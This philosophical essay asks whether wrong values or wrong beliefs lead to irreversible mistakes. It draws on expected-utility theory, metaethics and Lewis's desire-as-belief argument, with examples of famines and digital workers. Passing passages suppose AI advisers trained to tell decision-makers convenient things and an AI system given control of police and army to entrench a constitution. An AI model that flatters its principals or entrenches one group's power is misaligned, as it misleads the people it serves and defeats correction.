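# Wrong Values or Wrong Beliefs: Which Leads to Mistakes That Cannot Be Undone?

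## Value errors, belief errors and mistakes that cannot be undone

A person, an institution or a whole civilisation can make a bad choice because of a value error or a belief error. A value error is wanting the wrong outcomes or ranking outcomes wrongly. A belief error is holding a false or badly calibrated view about a non-moral matter of fact. Either error can lead to the same famine. A government that lets a province starve because it thinks the people there do not count has made a value error, while one that does so because its officials trusted inflated harvest figures has made a belief error.

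People recover from many mistakes by repealing laws, replacing governments or rebuilding towns, but some mistakes cannot be undone. Writers on the long-term future disagree about whether wrong values or wrong beliefs are more likely to cause them. These writers borrow terms from moral philosophy and from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain.

### Beliefs, desires and expected utility

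The distinction between value errors and belief errors rests on a familiar picture of action, in which people act from a belief and a desire together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who wants a yellow mango. On the most common theory of desire, her want is a disposition to do whatever she believes is likely to get her one, such as going to the fridge, going to the shop or asking a friend. If she goes to the fridge and finds it empty, her belief was wrong, but her desire needs no correction. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". Beliefs have the function of representing the world as it is, while desires, according to *desire and motivation*, a page in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, have the function of making the world fit them.

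Some philosophers reject such a clean division between value errors and belief errors. They hold that wanting something is just believing that it is good, a view that may go back to Socrates, so a wrong desire is also a false belief. David Lewis argued that this view leads to contradictions within standard decision theory, because rational people revise their beliefs and their desires in different ways. Others have replied to Lewis by reformulating the view. The definition of belief error avoids the dispute by covering only non-moral facts. Someone who wants the wrong thing because of a false belief about what is good has made a value error, whether or not desires are beliefs.

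Decision theory puts numbers on the picture. A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a claim, and a utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *p*(*s*) is the agent's credence that the world is in that state, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does *a* in that state. The agent should choose the act with the highest total. This simple form of the formula suits cases where the act doesn't affect which state is true. A belief error is an error in *p*, and a value error is an error in *u*.

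The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. A walker who wrongly put the chance of rain at 0.4 would calculate 6 for leaving it, and would leave it behind because of a belief error.

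The encyclopedia then keeps the probability of rain at 0.6 and changes the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. Free hands are still best and a soaking is still worst, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4. So an agent can rank every outcome correctly and still make a value error that changes what it does, by caring too much or too little about the differences between outcomes.

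Either number can be wrong only relative to a standard. Decision theorists often take *p* to be the agent's actual confidence and *u* to represent its actual preferences. The formula also works if *p* is the credence that the evidence warrants, and if *u* measures which outcomes are objectively better, as the philosopher John Broome holds. The agent's own numbers can then differ from the correct ones. The two candidate standards for values are the moral truth, if there is one, and the agent's idealised preferences, meaning what it would want if it knew more and had reasoned longer and better.

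Few agents calculate expected utility, and a parliament certainly does not. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a way to assess choices, however the agent reached them.

### A worked example: digital workers

Suppose a society can create digital workers, software minds that would do its labour, for a benefit of 5. The evidence warrants a credence of 0.5 that the workers would suffer, and their suffering, if real, deserves a weight of 100 on the same scale. The expected harm is 0.5 × 100 = 50, ten times the benefit, so the society should not create them.

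| | Credence that they suffer | Weight on the suffering | Expected harm | Benefit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 5 | Refrain |
| Belief error | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 5 | Go ahead |
| Value error | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Go ahead |

The society with the belief error cares about suffering as much as it should, but is almost sure that the workers feel nothing. The society with the value error is rightly unsure whether the workers suffer, but cares too little about suffering. Both arrive at an expected harm of 2, and both create the workers.

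Smaller errors than those in the table can also lead a society to go ahead. A society with the correct weight goes ahead once its credence drops below 0.05, and a society with the correct credence goes ahead once its weight drops below 10. Each threshold is a tenth of the correct figure because credence and weight are multiplied together. This doesn't show how often real societies get either one wrong by a factor of ten.

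The two societies respond differently to new evidence. Suppose someone proves that the workers suffer, so both societies raise their credence to 1. The society with the belief error started at 0.02, so its expected harm rises from 2 to 100, and it stops. The society with the value error started at 0.5, so its expected harm rises only from 2 to 4, and it carries on because 4 is still less than 5.

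A bad result does not by itself show that anyone made an error. If the society with the correct figures refrains and later learns that the workers would have felt nothing, it has missed a benefit through bad luck. A belief error also doesn't have to be anyone's fault. People who believe a falsehood outright are in error even if all their evidence supported it.

### Neighbouring failures

People value many things only because of what they believe those things will do. *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines terminal value as the value something has for its own sake, and instrumental value as the value it has because of its effects on other things. A state values secrecy instrumentally if it wants secrecy only because it thinks secrecy keeps its citizens safe. If openness would keep them safer, the state has made a belief error, even though its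 critics may well complain about its "values". Strictly speaking, value errors are errors about terminal values and how much weight each should get.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume emphasized in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that instrumental wants depend on beliefs. He wrote that I may long for a piece of fruit because I expect it to taste excellent, but stop longing for it once you convince me that I am mistaken. Hume thought a passion could be called unreasonable only when the person supposes that something exists when it does not, or chooses means that will not achieve the end, and both are belief errors. He therefore held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. One can agree with Hume about reason and still call that preference a value error if it is wrong by some other standard, such as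 idealised preferences.

Some bad choices involve neither a value error nor a belief error. In a failure of reasoning, a society might hold the correct credence and the correct weight but miscalculate, or never consider the possibility that the workers suffer. In a failure of will, the agent reaches the right conclusion but does something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes a man, Joseph, who judges one option better all things considered, then freely and intentionally takes another. Plato's Socrates denied that this ever happens. In a failure of coordination, every party may have the facts and the values right. Ten countries could each prefer a world without digital workers but still create them, because each has good reason to fear conquest by a neighbour that has them.

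Wrong values and wrong beliefs can both lead to the same mistake. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, gives several possible reasons why digital beings might be mistreated. Decision-makers might settle on wrong moral beliefs, or have the right ones and not care. They might hold false non-moral beliefs, perhaps because they trained their AI advisers to tell them convenient things. Or the people with the right beliefs and motives might lose out in the political system.

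A decision-maker who does not care about the moral truth is hard to classify, because he may know it perfectly well. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes an immortal dictator who learns what is valuable and ignores it, or who arranges never to learn it to avoid a change of heart. The dictator is making a value error in both versions, since value error is defined by what an agent wants. Joseph is not making a value error, at least if his better judgement reflects what he most deeply wants.

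### Irreversible mistakes and lock-in

An irreversible mistake is a choice whose bad result nobody can later repair, even if they recognise it. Human extinction is the standard example, but some irreversible mistakes leave everybody alive. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers a future in which groups claim star systems on a "finders keepers" basis, and star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer. The first claims could then stand indefinitely, and later generations would be unable to undo the division even if they thought it unjust.

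An existential risk is usually defined as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth too early, or cause a drastic and permanent loss of what that life could have achieved. A loss can also be permanent without being drastic. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If a future in which humanity survives without this government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Founding the government would therefore be an irreversible mistake, even though it would be the safest choice for anyone whose only aim was to avoid extinction.

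Lock-in is a state in which some feature of a civilisation, such as its values, beliefs or rulers, persists indefinitely. It is called epistemic lock-in when the feature is a set of beliefs or the sources people trust to form them. Forethought points out that in some of the most important cases the people in power could change course at any time but never will, even though the word suggests a trap that nobody can leave. It prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. "Notable" and "much less" are matters of degree, so there is no sharp line.

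Advanced AI matters here mainly because it could make values and institutions last. A dominant power could build an AI system to enforce a particular constitution, give it control of the police and the army, store copies in many places, and check later versions against the original to make sure their goal had not changed. Past rulers had no comparable tool, so they could not ensure that their successors would keep their values after they died.

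An irreversible act cannot be undone even after people learn the truth, whereas an irreversible state of mind persists because nobody will use a remedy, even if one is available. Both value errors and belief errors can become fixed in this second way. Forethought imagines people who can edit their own minds. A religious zealot chooses unshakeable certainty that one religion is true, so that no evidence could change the belief, and a political extremist chooses an irrevocable preference for one party. If the religion is false, the zealot has fixed a belief error in place. The extremist may have fixed a value error in place, and could learn every relevant fact without changing that preference.

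A state of mind can also lead to an irreversible act. If the zealot stays certain long enough to start a war that kills everyone, it no longer matters whether the certainty would have faded in another century.

### Moral error and mistopia

The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term "moral error" for one sort of permanent loss: a future whose inhabitants mostly endorse their civilisation, although it has lost an enormous amount of value because they prefer the wrong things. He also coined "mistopia" for any society that turns out only a small fraction as good as was possible. A mistopia could still be much better than the world today. MacAskill thinks moral error is its most likely form.

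*No Easy Eutopia* uses the expected-utility formula to define phrases such as "a small fraction as good." One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of near-term extinction is preferable to the certainty of the second. By the same reasoning, a future with a tenth of the value of the best one is as good as a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would choose the certainty of a happy and peaceful world over that gamble, and so have some reason to doubt that such a world could be a mistopia.

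In one example, a technically advanced society could fill the future with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no autonomy or growth. This is close to ideal if pleasure is all that makes a life go well, but almost everything of value is missing if knowledge, friendship and achievement matter too. If only pleasure counts, a society that chose rich human lives instead would be making the opposite mistake.

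Giving digital beings too few rights or too many carries a similar risk. People might own them as they own software today, and leave them far worse off than they could have been. Or people might give them the vote, and a fast-growing digital population would soon control most of society. That would be a catastrophe on any view that gives special importance to human values.

Complaints from the inhabitants would not reveal the mistake in either example. Future societies will probably design most of the beings they create, including their preferences, and can design them to approve of the world they live in. The inhabitants' approval is therefore weak evidence that a future has gone well.

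A value error is a fault in what an agent wants. A single person can make one and correct it a week later, whereas a moral error is a whole future that goes wrong with the consent of the people living in it. MacAskill traces some such futures to mistakes of fact rather than bad values. If people wrongly concluded that nobody could ever settle another star system, they might never build the larger, good civilisation they could have had. This case fits poorly with a definition based on preferences for the wrong things, and some readers have objected to the name "moral error" on related grounds.

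Asking whether wrong values or wrong beliefs lead to mistakes that cannot be undone raises three questions. The first is which error is more dangerous when the result is permanent. That depends on how common each error is among those with the power to do lasting damage, how much value it destroys, and whether anyone is likely to correct it in time. The second is how the errors interact. A society that profits from digital workers, for example, has a motive to believe they feel nothing, and a society that believes this has little reason to ask how much their suffering would matter. The third is how the framing affects the remedies people look for. People who see a possible catastrophe as a problem of values will tend to turn to moral reflection, while those who see it as a problem of beliefs will look for better evidence and more trustworthy sources.

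## What it means to be wrong about values

The two standards for judging values, the moral truth and an agent's idealised preferences, come from rival theories in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any are true. These theories differ on which errors are errors of value and which are errors of belief, and some make it doubtful that anyone's values can be wrong.

### Moral realism

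Moral realists think that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone believes or wants. If a government lets a province starve because it thinks the people there do not matter morally, a realist would say that it has a fact wrong, because they do matter. The government's value error rests on a false belief, but that belief is about morality, so more accurate harvest data would not correct it.

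Realists disagree about whether a true moral belief would have been enough to save the province. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes two positions. Internalists think moral beliefs motivate by their nature, so anyone who really believes that stealing is wrong will be more averse to stealing, other things being equal. Externalists think a person could come to believe this without becoming any more averse to stealing.

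If internalism is true, officials who feel no pull towards sending grain do not believe that the provincials count, so their indifference always involves a false or missing moral belief. Officials who do believe it may still feel a pull too weak to overcome ambition or fear. If externalism is true, officials could know that the provincials count, feel no pull to help them, and let them starve. Their value error would then involve no false belief.

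People can also stay wrong about values in different ways under the two positions. An internalist would expect selfish people to avoid learning moral facts that might motivate them to act against their own interests, and Forethought suggests that this may be why people dislike lectures about giving to charity. If externalism is true, they can listen and agree that they ought to give without becoming motivated to do it. The immortal dictator who arranges never to learn what is valuable, for fear of a change of heart, is acting as if internalism were true.

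Much also depends on why a person pursues a goal. Alice might help the poor because she cares about them, and carry on even if she learned that something else would do more good. Or she might help them because she thinks it is the best thing to do, and switch if she learned otherwise. Philosophers call this second motive a desire to promote the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever the good turns out to be. If that is her only motive, all her mistakes about what to promote result from false beliefs, moral or factual. But Forethought doubts that many people are like this. It thinks people are better described as liking various things, including their own power, and wanting more of them. So even if realism is true, correcting someone's moral beliefs will not always correct what they want.

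### Idealised preferences

Subjectivists think that what is good depends on what people want. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a popular form of this view that he calls idealising subjectivism. Under this view, what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value, so you are wrong about values when your present preferences differ from your idealised ones.

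False beliefs about ordinary facts can create this gap. Suppose the officials grew up on invented stories about atrocities committed by the people of the province, and came to want those people's suffering for its own sake. Their hatred is terminal, so unlike the longing for fruit in Hume's example, it may outlast their belief in the stories. If they would lose the hatred after learning more and reflecting well, it is a value error that began as a belief error. If they would keep it, there is no gap, and an idealising subjectivist has to say they are not making a value error.

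It is hard to say what "reflecting well" means, though. People would have to decide how to resolve conflicts between their preferences, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far they are willing to drift from their original preferences. Wei Dai's post *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* covers positions from full moral realism to the absence of any normative facts. It includes the possibility that reflection is a "divergent process", where your conclusions might depend on the order in which you met the arguments, or on whether you had coffee beforehand. In that case there would be no single set of idealised preferences to use as the standard, and the same preference could be an error according to one course of reflection and correct according to another.

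A subjectivist could reply that one way of reflecting is objectively the right one. Forethought points out that this fits poorly with the reasons for being a subjectivist, since someone who doubts that there are objective facts about what is good has little reason to believe in objective facts about how to reflect on it. Even if each person's reflection had a single endpoint, different people might not reach the same conclusions.

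Critics also ask why a subjectivist should idealise people's desires at all. Repairing a watch can make it more accurate only because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. But if people's desires make things good, it is not obvious why anyone should correct those desires first. One answer is that most people want their desires to rest on good information. That seems true, but it gives people who lack this wish no reason to idealise.

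Carlsmith concludes that, without some strong empirical assumptions, idealised preferences cannot have the authority that some people hope for. The version he favours consists mostly of two modest observations: people can make instrumental mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give the verdicts of hypothetical versions of themselves. The instrumental mistakes are belief errors, so on this version whether someone has made a value error depends partly on which hypothetical selves they have decided to listen to.

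### Values that would survive all reflection

Simple subjectivism drops the idealisation, so one outcome is better than another if and only if you actually prefer it. Officials who want the provincials to starve are therefore not wrong by their own standard, whatever caused their hatred. Outsiders who want the provincials to live can correctly call the famine bad, but only by the standard of their own preferences.

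Carlsmith's *Subjectivism and moral authority* uses the example of a paperclip maximiser, an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it knows every fact, reasons perfectly and still wants only paperclips, neither a simple nor an idealising subjectivist can say that it has made any error. People would have excellent reasons to stop it, but those reasons would come from what people want.

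Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements are not beliefs. On their view, someone who calls cruelty wrong is expressing disapproval of it, and there is no moral fact for the disapproval to misrepresent. Yet people do worry that their moral views are mistaken. Quasi-realists such as Simon Blackburn try to make sense of this worry without appealing to moral facts. On Blackburn's account, my moral view is mistaken if some improvement, such as better information or more consistent thinking, would lead me to give it up.

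Andy Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that this account fails in one case. Suppose I wonder whether I am fundamentally wrong, meaning that one of my moral views is mistaken but would survive every improvement. By the quasi-realist's definition, a mistaken view is one that some improvement would lead me to abandon, so none of my views can be fundamentally wrong. I can coherently think that other people are fundamentally wrong, because they might keep views that I would reject, but I cannot coherently think it about myself. Blackburn has defended quasi-realism against this argument, and philosophers still disagree about it.

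This case matters a great deal for permanent mistakes because a civilisation could reflect as carefully as it can, settle on a view that no further reflection would change, and build its institutions around that view for ever. A realist can say that it may have thrown away almost everything of value. An idealising subjectivist can say so only if the civilisation's reflection fell short, and a quasi-realist who lives there may be unable to take the possibility seriously. MacAskill's idea of moral error therefore needs a standard by which the inhabitants who endorse such a future can be wrong. Realism supplies one, however they reached their view.

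### Lewis on desire as belief

In *Desire as belief* (1988), the American philosopher David Lewis defended Hume's claim that "we are moved entirely by desire" against the view that desires are beliefs about what is good. He expressed the opposing view as an equation and tried to show that no rational agent could satisfy it.

Let *p* be the agent's credences, and let V(*A*) be how strongly the agent desires that *A* be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *A*°, pronounced "A-halo", be the claim that *A* would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that for any rational agent and any *A*,

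V(*A*) = *p*(*A*°)

Someone who is 70% sure that a new dam would be good should want the dam to degree 0.7. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, gives a short version of the argument that Lewis published in 1996:

1. The equation has to keep holding as the agent learns things. Once the agent learns that *A* is true, its desire for *A* must equal *p*(*A*° | *A*), its credence that *A* is good given that *A* is true.
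2. Learning that *A* is true does not change how desirable *A* is. Later writers call this assumption Invariance.
3. It follows that *p*(*A*°) = *p*(*A*° | *A*). News that the dam will be built must leave the agent exactly as confident as before that the dam is good.
4. Standard updating, in which the agent rules out possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion, does not preserve this equality.

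To illustrate the last step with numbers, suppose the agent starts out giving equal credence to four possibilities, and then learns only that either the dam will be built or it would be good to build it, or both.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built, and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

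Before the news, the agent's credence that the dam would be good is 1/2, and so is its credence that the dam would be good given that it is built. After the news, the first credence rises to 2/3 and the second stays at 1/2. The desire-as-belief equation requires the agent to want the dam to degree 2/3, but the equation and Invariance together require 1/2, and the agent can't do both. Lewis thought it clear that rational people may update in the standard way, so he rejected the equation.

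Lewis's original 1988 proof was more complicated and covered evidence that shifts credences without making anything certain. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that weakening the equation, for example by requiring desires only to be close to the matching credences, would not help because the gap can be large. Some philosophers drew sweeping conclusions from the argument. Campbell quotes Graham Oddie calling it "a massive problem for realism about value" and Ruth Weintraub saying that it entails subjectivism about ethics.

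John Broome thought that Lewis had chosen the wrong equation. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), he proposed that a rational person desires something to the degree of the goodness they expect from it:

V(*A*) = Σᵢ *i* × *p*(*G*ᵢ | *A*)

Here *G*ᵢ is the claim that the world is good to degree *i*. If building the dam would give a 0.6 chance of a world that is good to degree 10 and a 0.4 chance of one that is good to degree 5, the agent should desire it to degree 8. Broome argued that this is consistent with decision theory and that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept it. The two sides disagree about what makes a world good. Hume's followers think it is ultimately people's desires, and their opponents think it is something else.

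An agent using Broome's formula can misjudge how likely the good and bad worlds are, which is a belief error, or how good a world is, which is a value error. A moral realist can say that the value error is also a false belief about morality, but the two errors still enter the formula in different places.

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but think it has a loophole. Lewis assumes that "the dam would be good" is the same claim before and after the agent updates. If the sentence instead means something like "I approve of the dam", the claim it expresses depends on the speaker's state of mind, as with "I am hungry", and can change as the agent's credences change. The proof then fails because it compares credences in what may be two different claims.

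One problem with this way out is that if John calls the dam good and Mary calls it bad, they have not contradicted each other, because each is only reporting an attitude. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat conflicting attitudes as a sign that somebody formed theirs badly. They point out that some people who think goodness is objective can also use the loophole. These people may say that the *right* act is the one that maximises expected goodness given the agent's own credences. "Right" then varies with the agent while "good" does not, and the agent can still be mistaken about what is good.

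Others reject Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which desirability is usually taken to measure how welcome a piece of news would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly news, so its desirability is close to neutral. How much you desire something therefore generally changes with your credence in it, and the argument fails at its second step.

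Bradley and Stefánsson still think the simple equation is false, because it doesn't allow for degrees of goodness. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall off your boat. Your credence that saving Ann would be good is 0.9, and your credence that saving both would be good is 0.95. According to the equation, saving both is only about 5% more desirable than saving Ann alone, but it should be roughly twice as desirable. Bradley and Stefánsson favour a version of Broome's formula in which the worlds that count as good to a given degree can change as the agent learns more.

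Campbell objects instead to the table above, which treats whether the dam is built as independent of whether it is good. Campbell argues that anyone who accepts the equation must reject that independence. Changing the decision theory may not answer Lewis's objection, however. Williams (2010) argues in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that versions of it return even if the theory values acts by what they cause.

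Lewis's argument therefore does much less damage to realism than Oddie and Weintraub supposed. It concerns one equation about the desires of perfectly rational agents. Bradley and Stefánsson note that subjectivists could read *A*° as "*A* would satisfy my considered desires", which would make the argument just as awkward for them. A realist can also give up the equation and still believe that the officials who let the province starve were mistaken about a moral fact.

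### Questions that evidence may never settle

Some views that shape large decisions are hard to classify as either values or ordinary beliefs. In writing on AI safety, a recent name for the subjects of these views is "wisdom concepts". Our views about these concepts help define what it means for a decision to be a catastrophic mistake, and nobody can clearly verify that one view is more correct than another.

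Prior credences, the ones people hold before seeing the evidence, are an example. Suppose two societies are deciding whether to create digital workers, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the workers would suffer as if they would not. The first society starts with a credence of 0.5 that they would suffer and ends at about 0.91, while the second starts at 0.001 and ends at about 0.01. If the suffering deserves a weight of 100 and creating the workers has a benefit of 5, the expected harms are about 91 and 1, so only the second society creates them.

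Neither society misread the evidence. Critics of the one that went ahead have to argue that 0.001 was an unreasonable starting probability, and they cannot show this from the same evidence, since what it supports depends on the starting probability. A good record on other questions would carry some weight, but less here, because nobody has met digital workers before.

Choosing a decision theory raises a similar problem. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Causal decision theorists take both, because nothing they do now can change what is in the closed box. Evidential decision theorists usually take only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it holds the million.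 Two people can agree on all these facts, want money equally, and still choose differently.

Anthropic reasoning concerns what you should infer from the fact that you exist and observe things. Suppose a coin toss decided whether to create one person or a thousand, and you know only that you are one of the people created. Under one rule, you should assign each outcome a probability of 1/2, while under another you should be almost certain that a thousand people were created, because you could then be any one of them. Each rule has strange consequences in other cases, but refusing to reason from your own observations at all would undermine ordinary science in a very large universe.

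Population ethics asks how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. A total utilitarian compares them by adding up everyone's wellbeing. Forethought calculates that the United States would now have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, and says that a total utilitarian could see the fall as an enormous loss. Others think that nobody is worse off for never having been born. Mistakes about this question are value errors by definition, but it is not clear how anyone would discover them, especially since people who were never born cannot object.

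Which beings are conscious looks more like a question of fact. If so, a society that wrongly thinks its digital workers feel nothing has made a belief error, and proof that they suffer would correct it. But people do not agree on what would count as proof. The workers' own reports may be poor evidence, since their makers could design them never to complain. Agreeing on a general theory would not settle everything either. Forethought imagines two people who both think that only pleasure matters and that the right computations produce it. They could still disagree about which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best.

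A mistake about a wisdom concept can become permanent without anyone being wrong about an ordinary fact. Suppose an AI system commits itself to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its present self would have wanted, and defines "maximally wise" using its present hypotheses and its present rules for setting priors. If it later comes to think that rational belief does not work through priors, a binding commitment would still make it act on the theory it has rejected. Handing such questions to AI is not a simple solution either, since the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, identifies the lack of verifiable answers as the biggest part of the challenge.

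### Building on one theory of ethics

Metaethics meets both conditions for a wisdom concept, and Dai thinks people are far too confident about it. In *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Dai describes interning in a cryptography department and being assigned to break a random number generator that a confident colleague had invented. Dai had no experience in that kind of code-breaking but soon found a clean attack, and the colleague gave up the design. Cryptographers learn from such episodes to distrust their own inventions. Philosophers rarely get the chance to learn this, because a critic can usually show only that an idea has strange implications, which its defender can accept.

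It is dangerous to build a powerful system on a theory that nobody can test in this way. Dai gives two examples in the discussion below the post. If moral realism is true, aligning an AI with human values would be "pointless", and designers should build one that can find out and follow the moral truth. That design would be disastrous if realism is false. If non-cognitivism is true, people cannot be wrong about their values, so a designer might see no need for an AI that helps people think about them. Leaving out that help would be disastrous if people can be wrong. Dai suspects that many alignment researchers take a side without noticing, by ignoring the question of how people should reflect on their values.

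"Pointless" is probably too strong. If some people want to find out what is really good, an AI that serves them could help them do so even if realism is true. One reader objected that the comparison with cryptography is weak, because cryptographers can fall back on well-tested algorithms and metaethics has no theory of similar standing. Dai replied that the comparison was about overconfidence, which is common in both fields. The reader's point arguably makes the problem worse, because there is no safe default to recommend. Dai's first suggestion is to look for designs that give an outcome that is at least acceptable on every plausible theory.

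### A working distinction

People who disagree about metaethics can still ask whether ordinary evidence could correct an error. Ordinary evidence means observations, records, experiments and calculations that people with different values would accept as relevant. A visit to the granaries could have corrected the government that trusted inflated harvest figures, but the government that thinks the provincials do not count could visit every granary and starving village and still make the same choice. Realists, subjectivists and non-cognitivists can all recognise this difference, though they disagree about what is wrong with the callous government, or whether it is mistaken at all.

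An error is a belief error if evidence bears on it, even if the person refuses to look at that evidence. A minister who won't open the harvest reports has still made a belief error. The officials who learned to hate the province from invented stories are a mixed case. If they stop hating the provincials once they learn that the stories were false, it makes practical sense to treat the hatred as part of the belief error, because evidence was enough to remove it. If the hatred remains, they have a value error caused by a false belief, and more facts about the province will not correct it.

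Priors, decision theory and anthropic reasoning belong with neither values nor facts. Ordinary evidence may never correct a mistake about them, but a person can make one without wanting anything bad. Population ethics belongs with values and consciousness with facts, although errors about either may be just as hard to detect. Consciousness might become an ordinary factual question if scientists found a measure of it that people accepted even when it went against their interests. Until then, a society that creates digital workers cannot count on evidence to reveal a mistake about whether they are conscious.

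## Whether conduct reveals which error was made

When a governor keeps his grain while a province starves, his decision does not show whether he misjudged the harvest or cared too little about the people. In expected-utility theory, a choice depends on how likely a person thinks each outcome is, multiplied by how much he values it, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. Even someone who knew every choice the governor would ever make might therefore be unable to tell the two errors apart.

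### Two governors who always choose alike

Suppose a governor has to decide whether to send grain before the harvest reports come in. The evidence warrants a credence of 0.5 that the harvest has failed. If it has, a famine will follow, with a loss of 36, unless he sends grain. Sending grain is certain to prevent the famine but involves a loss of 9. The expected loss is 9 if he sends the grain and 0.5 × 36 = 18 if he keeps it, so he should send it.

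A misinformed governor values everything correctly but puts the chance of a failed harvest at only 0.1. A departing governor estimates that chance correctly, but he knows that the king recalls governors whenever a harvest fails, and he cares only a ninth as much about what happens to the province or its treasury after he leaves. So if the harvest has failed, he counts the famine as a loss of 4 and the grain as a loss of 1.

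| | Credence that the harvest failed | Loss if it failed (send / keep) | Loss if it did not (send / keep) | Expected loss (send / keep) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | 0.5 | 9 / 36 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 18 | Send |
| Misinformed governor | 0.1 | 9 / 36 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 3.6 | Keep |
| Departing governor | 0.5 | 1 / 4 | 9 / 0 | 5 / 2 | Keep |

The two governors would also agree about every other option. The misinformed governor's figures can be converted into the departing governor's in two steps. The first step multiplies the credence in a failed harvest by 9 and divides every loss in that state by 9, which leaves each product *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) unchanged. Both credences are then 0.9, so the second step divides them by 1.8 to make them add up to 1. This shrinks every expected loss by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

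Both governors would want odds of more than nine to one before betting the treasury's money on a failed harvest, so offering them the bet would not reveal which error each had made. The misinformed governor wants those odds because he thinks a failed harvest is unlikely, and the departing governor wants them because he hardly cares about money that the treasury would win after he has left.

Decision theorists often rule out cases like the departing governor by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) showed that this assumption does not determine a person's credences, because an observer still has to decide which outcomes count as the same. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the exchange rate will be either 100 or 200 yen to the dollar, and a trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays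 a dollar if the rate is 100 and a ticket that pays a dollar if it is 200. If a dollar is worth the same to her at both rates, she must think the rates equally likely. But the same tickets can be described as paying 100 yen and 200 yen. If a yen is worth the same to her at both rates, she must think a rate of 100 twice as likely, to make up for the smaller payment. Her choices therefore fit a credence of either 1/2 or 2/3 in a rate of 100, depending on which currency the observer assumes has constant value to her.

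More generally, an observer can explain an agent's choices using any credences that rule out the same states as the agent's own, by adjusting the utilities in each state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane also proved that a richer set of preferences would identify both the credences and the utilities. These preferences are about imaginary lotteries that decide the state of the world as well as the prize, such as a coin toss between a failed harvest with grain sent and a good harvest with none. The agent's own credences don't affect choices between such lotteries, so these choices reveal the utilities alone, and ordinary choices then reveal the credences. But nobody can offer a governor a lottery over harvests, so an observer would have to ask him what he would choose and trust the answer.

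### When the agent may also be irrational

Both governors calculate correctly, but real people also forget things, plan badly and misjudge probabilities in systematic ways. This gives an observer even more ways to explain what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) because some AI researchers want machines to learn what people value by watching them.

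Their model has three parts. A reward function *R* scores each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. A policy π states what the person does in every situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including false beliefs, biases and failures of reasoning. The observer knows the whole policy and has to infer the planner and the reward function from it.

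Behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed policy regardless. A machine that tried to serve a person using only their behaviour as evidence would be taking a large risk. Whatever it did, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

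Scientists usually deal with too many possible explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Applied to a governor who keeps his grain, three of them are:

- He wants nothing, and his behaviour is a fixed routine.
- He is perfectly rational, and all he wants in each situation is to do exactly what he does.
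- He is perfectly irrational, and always does what he least wants to do.

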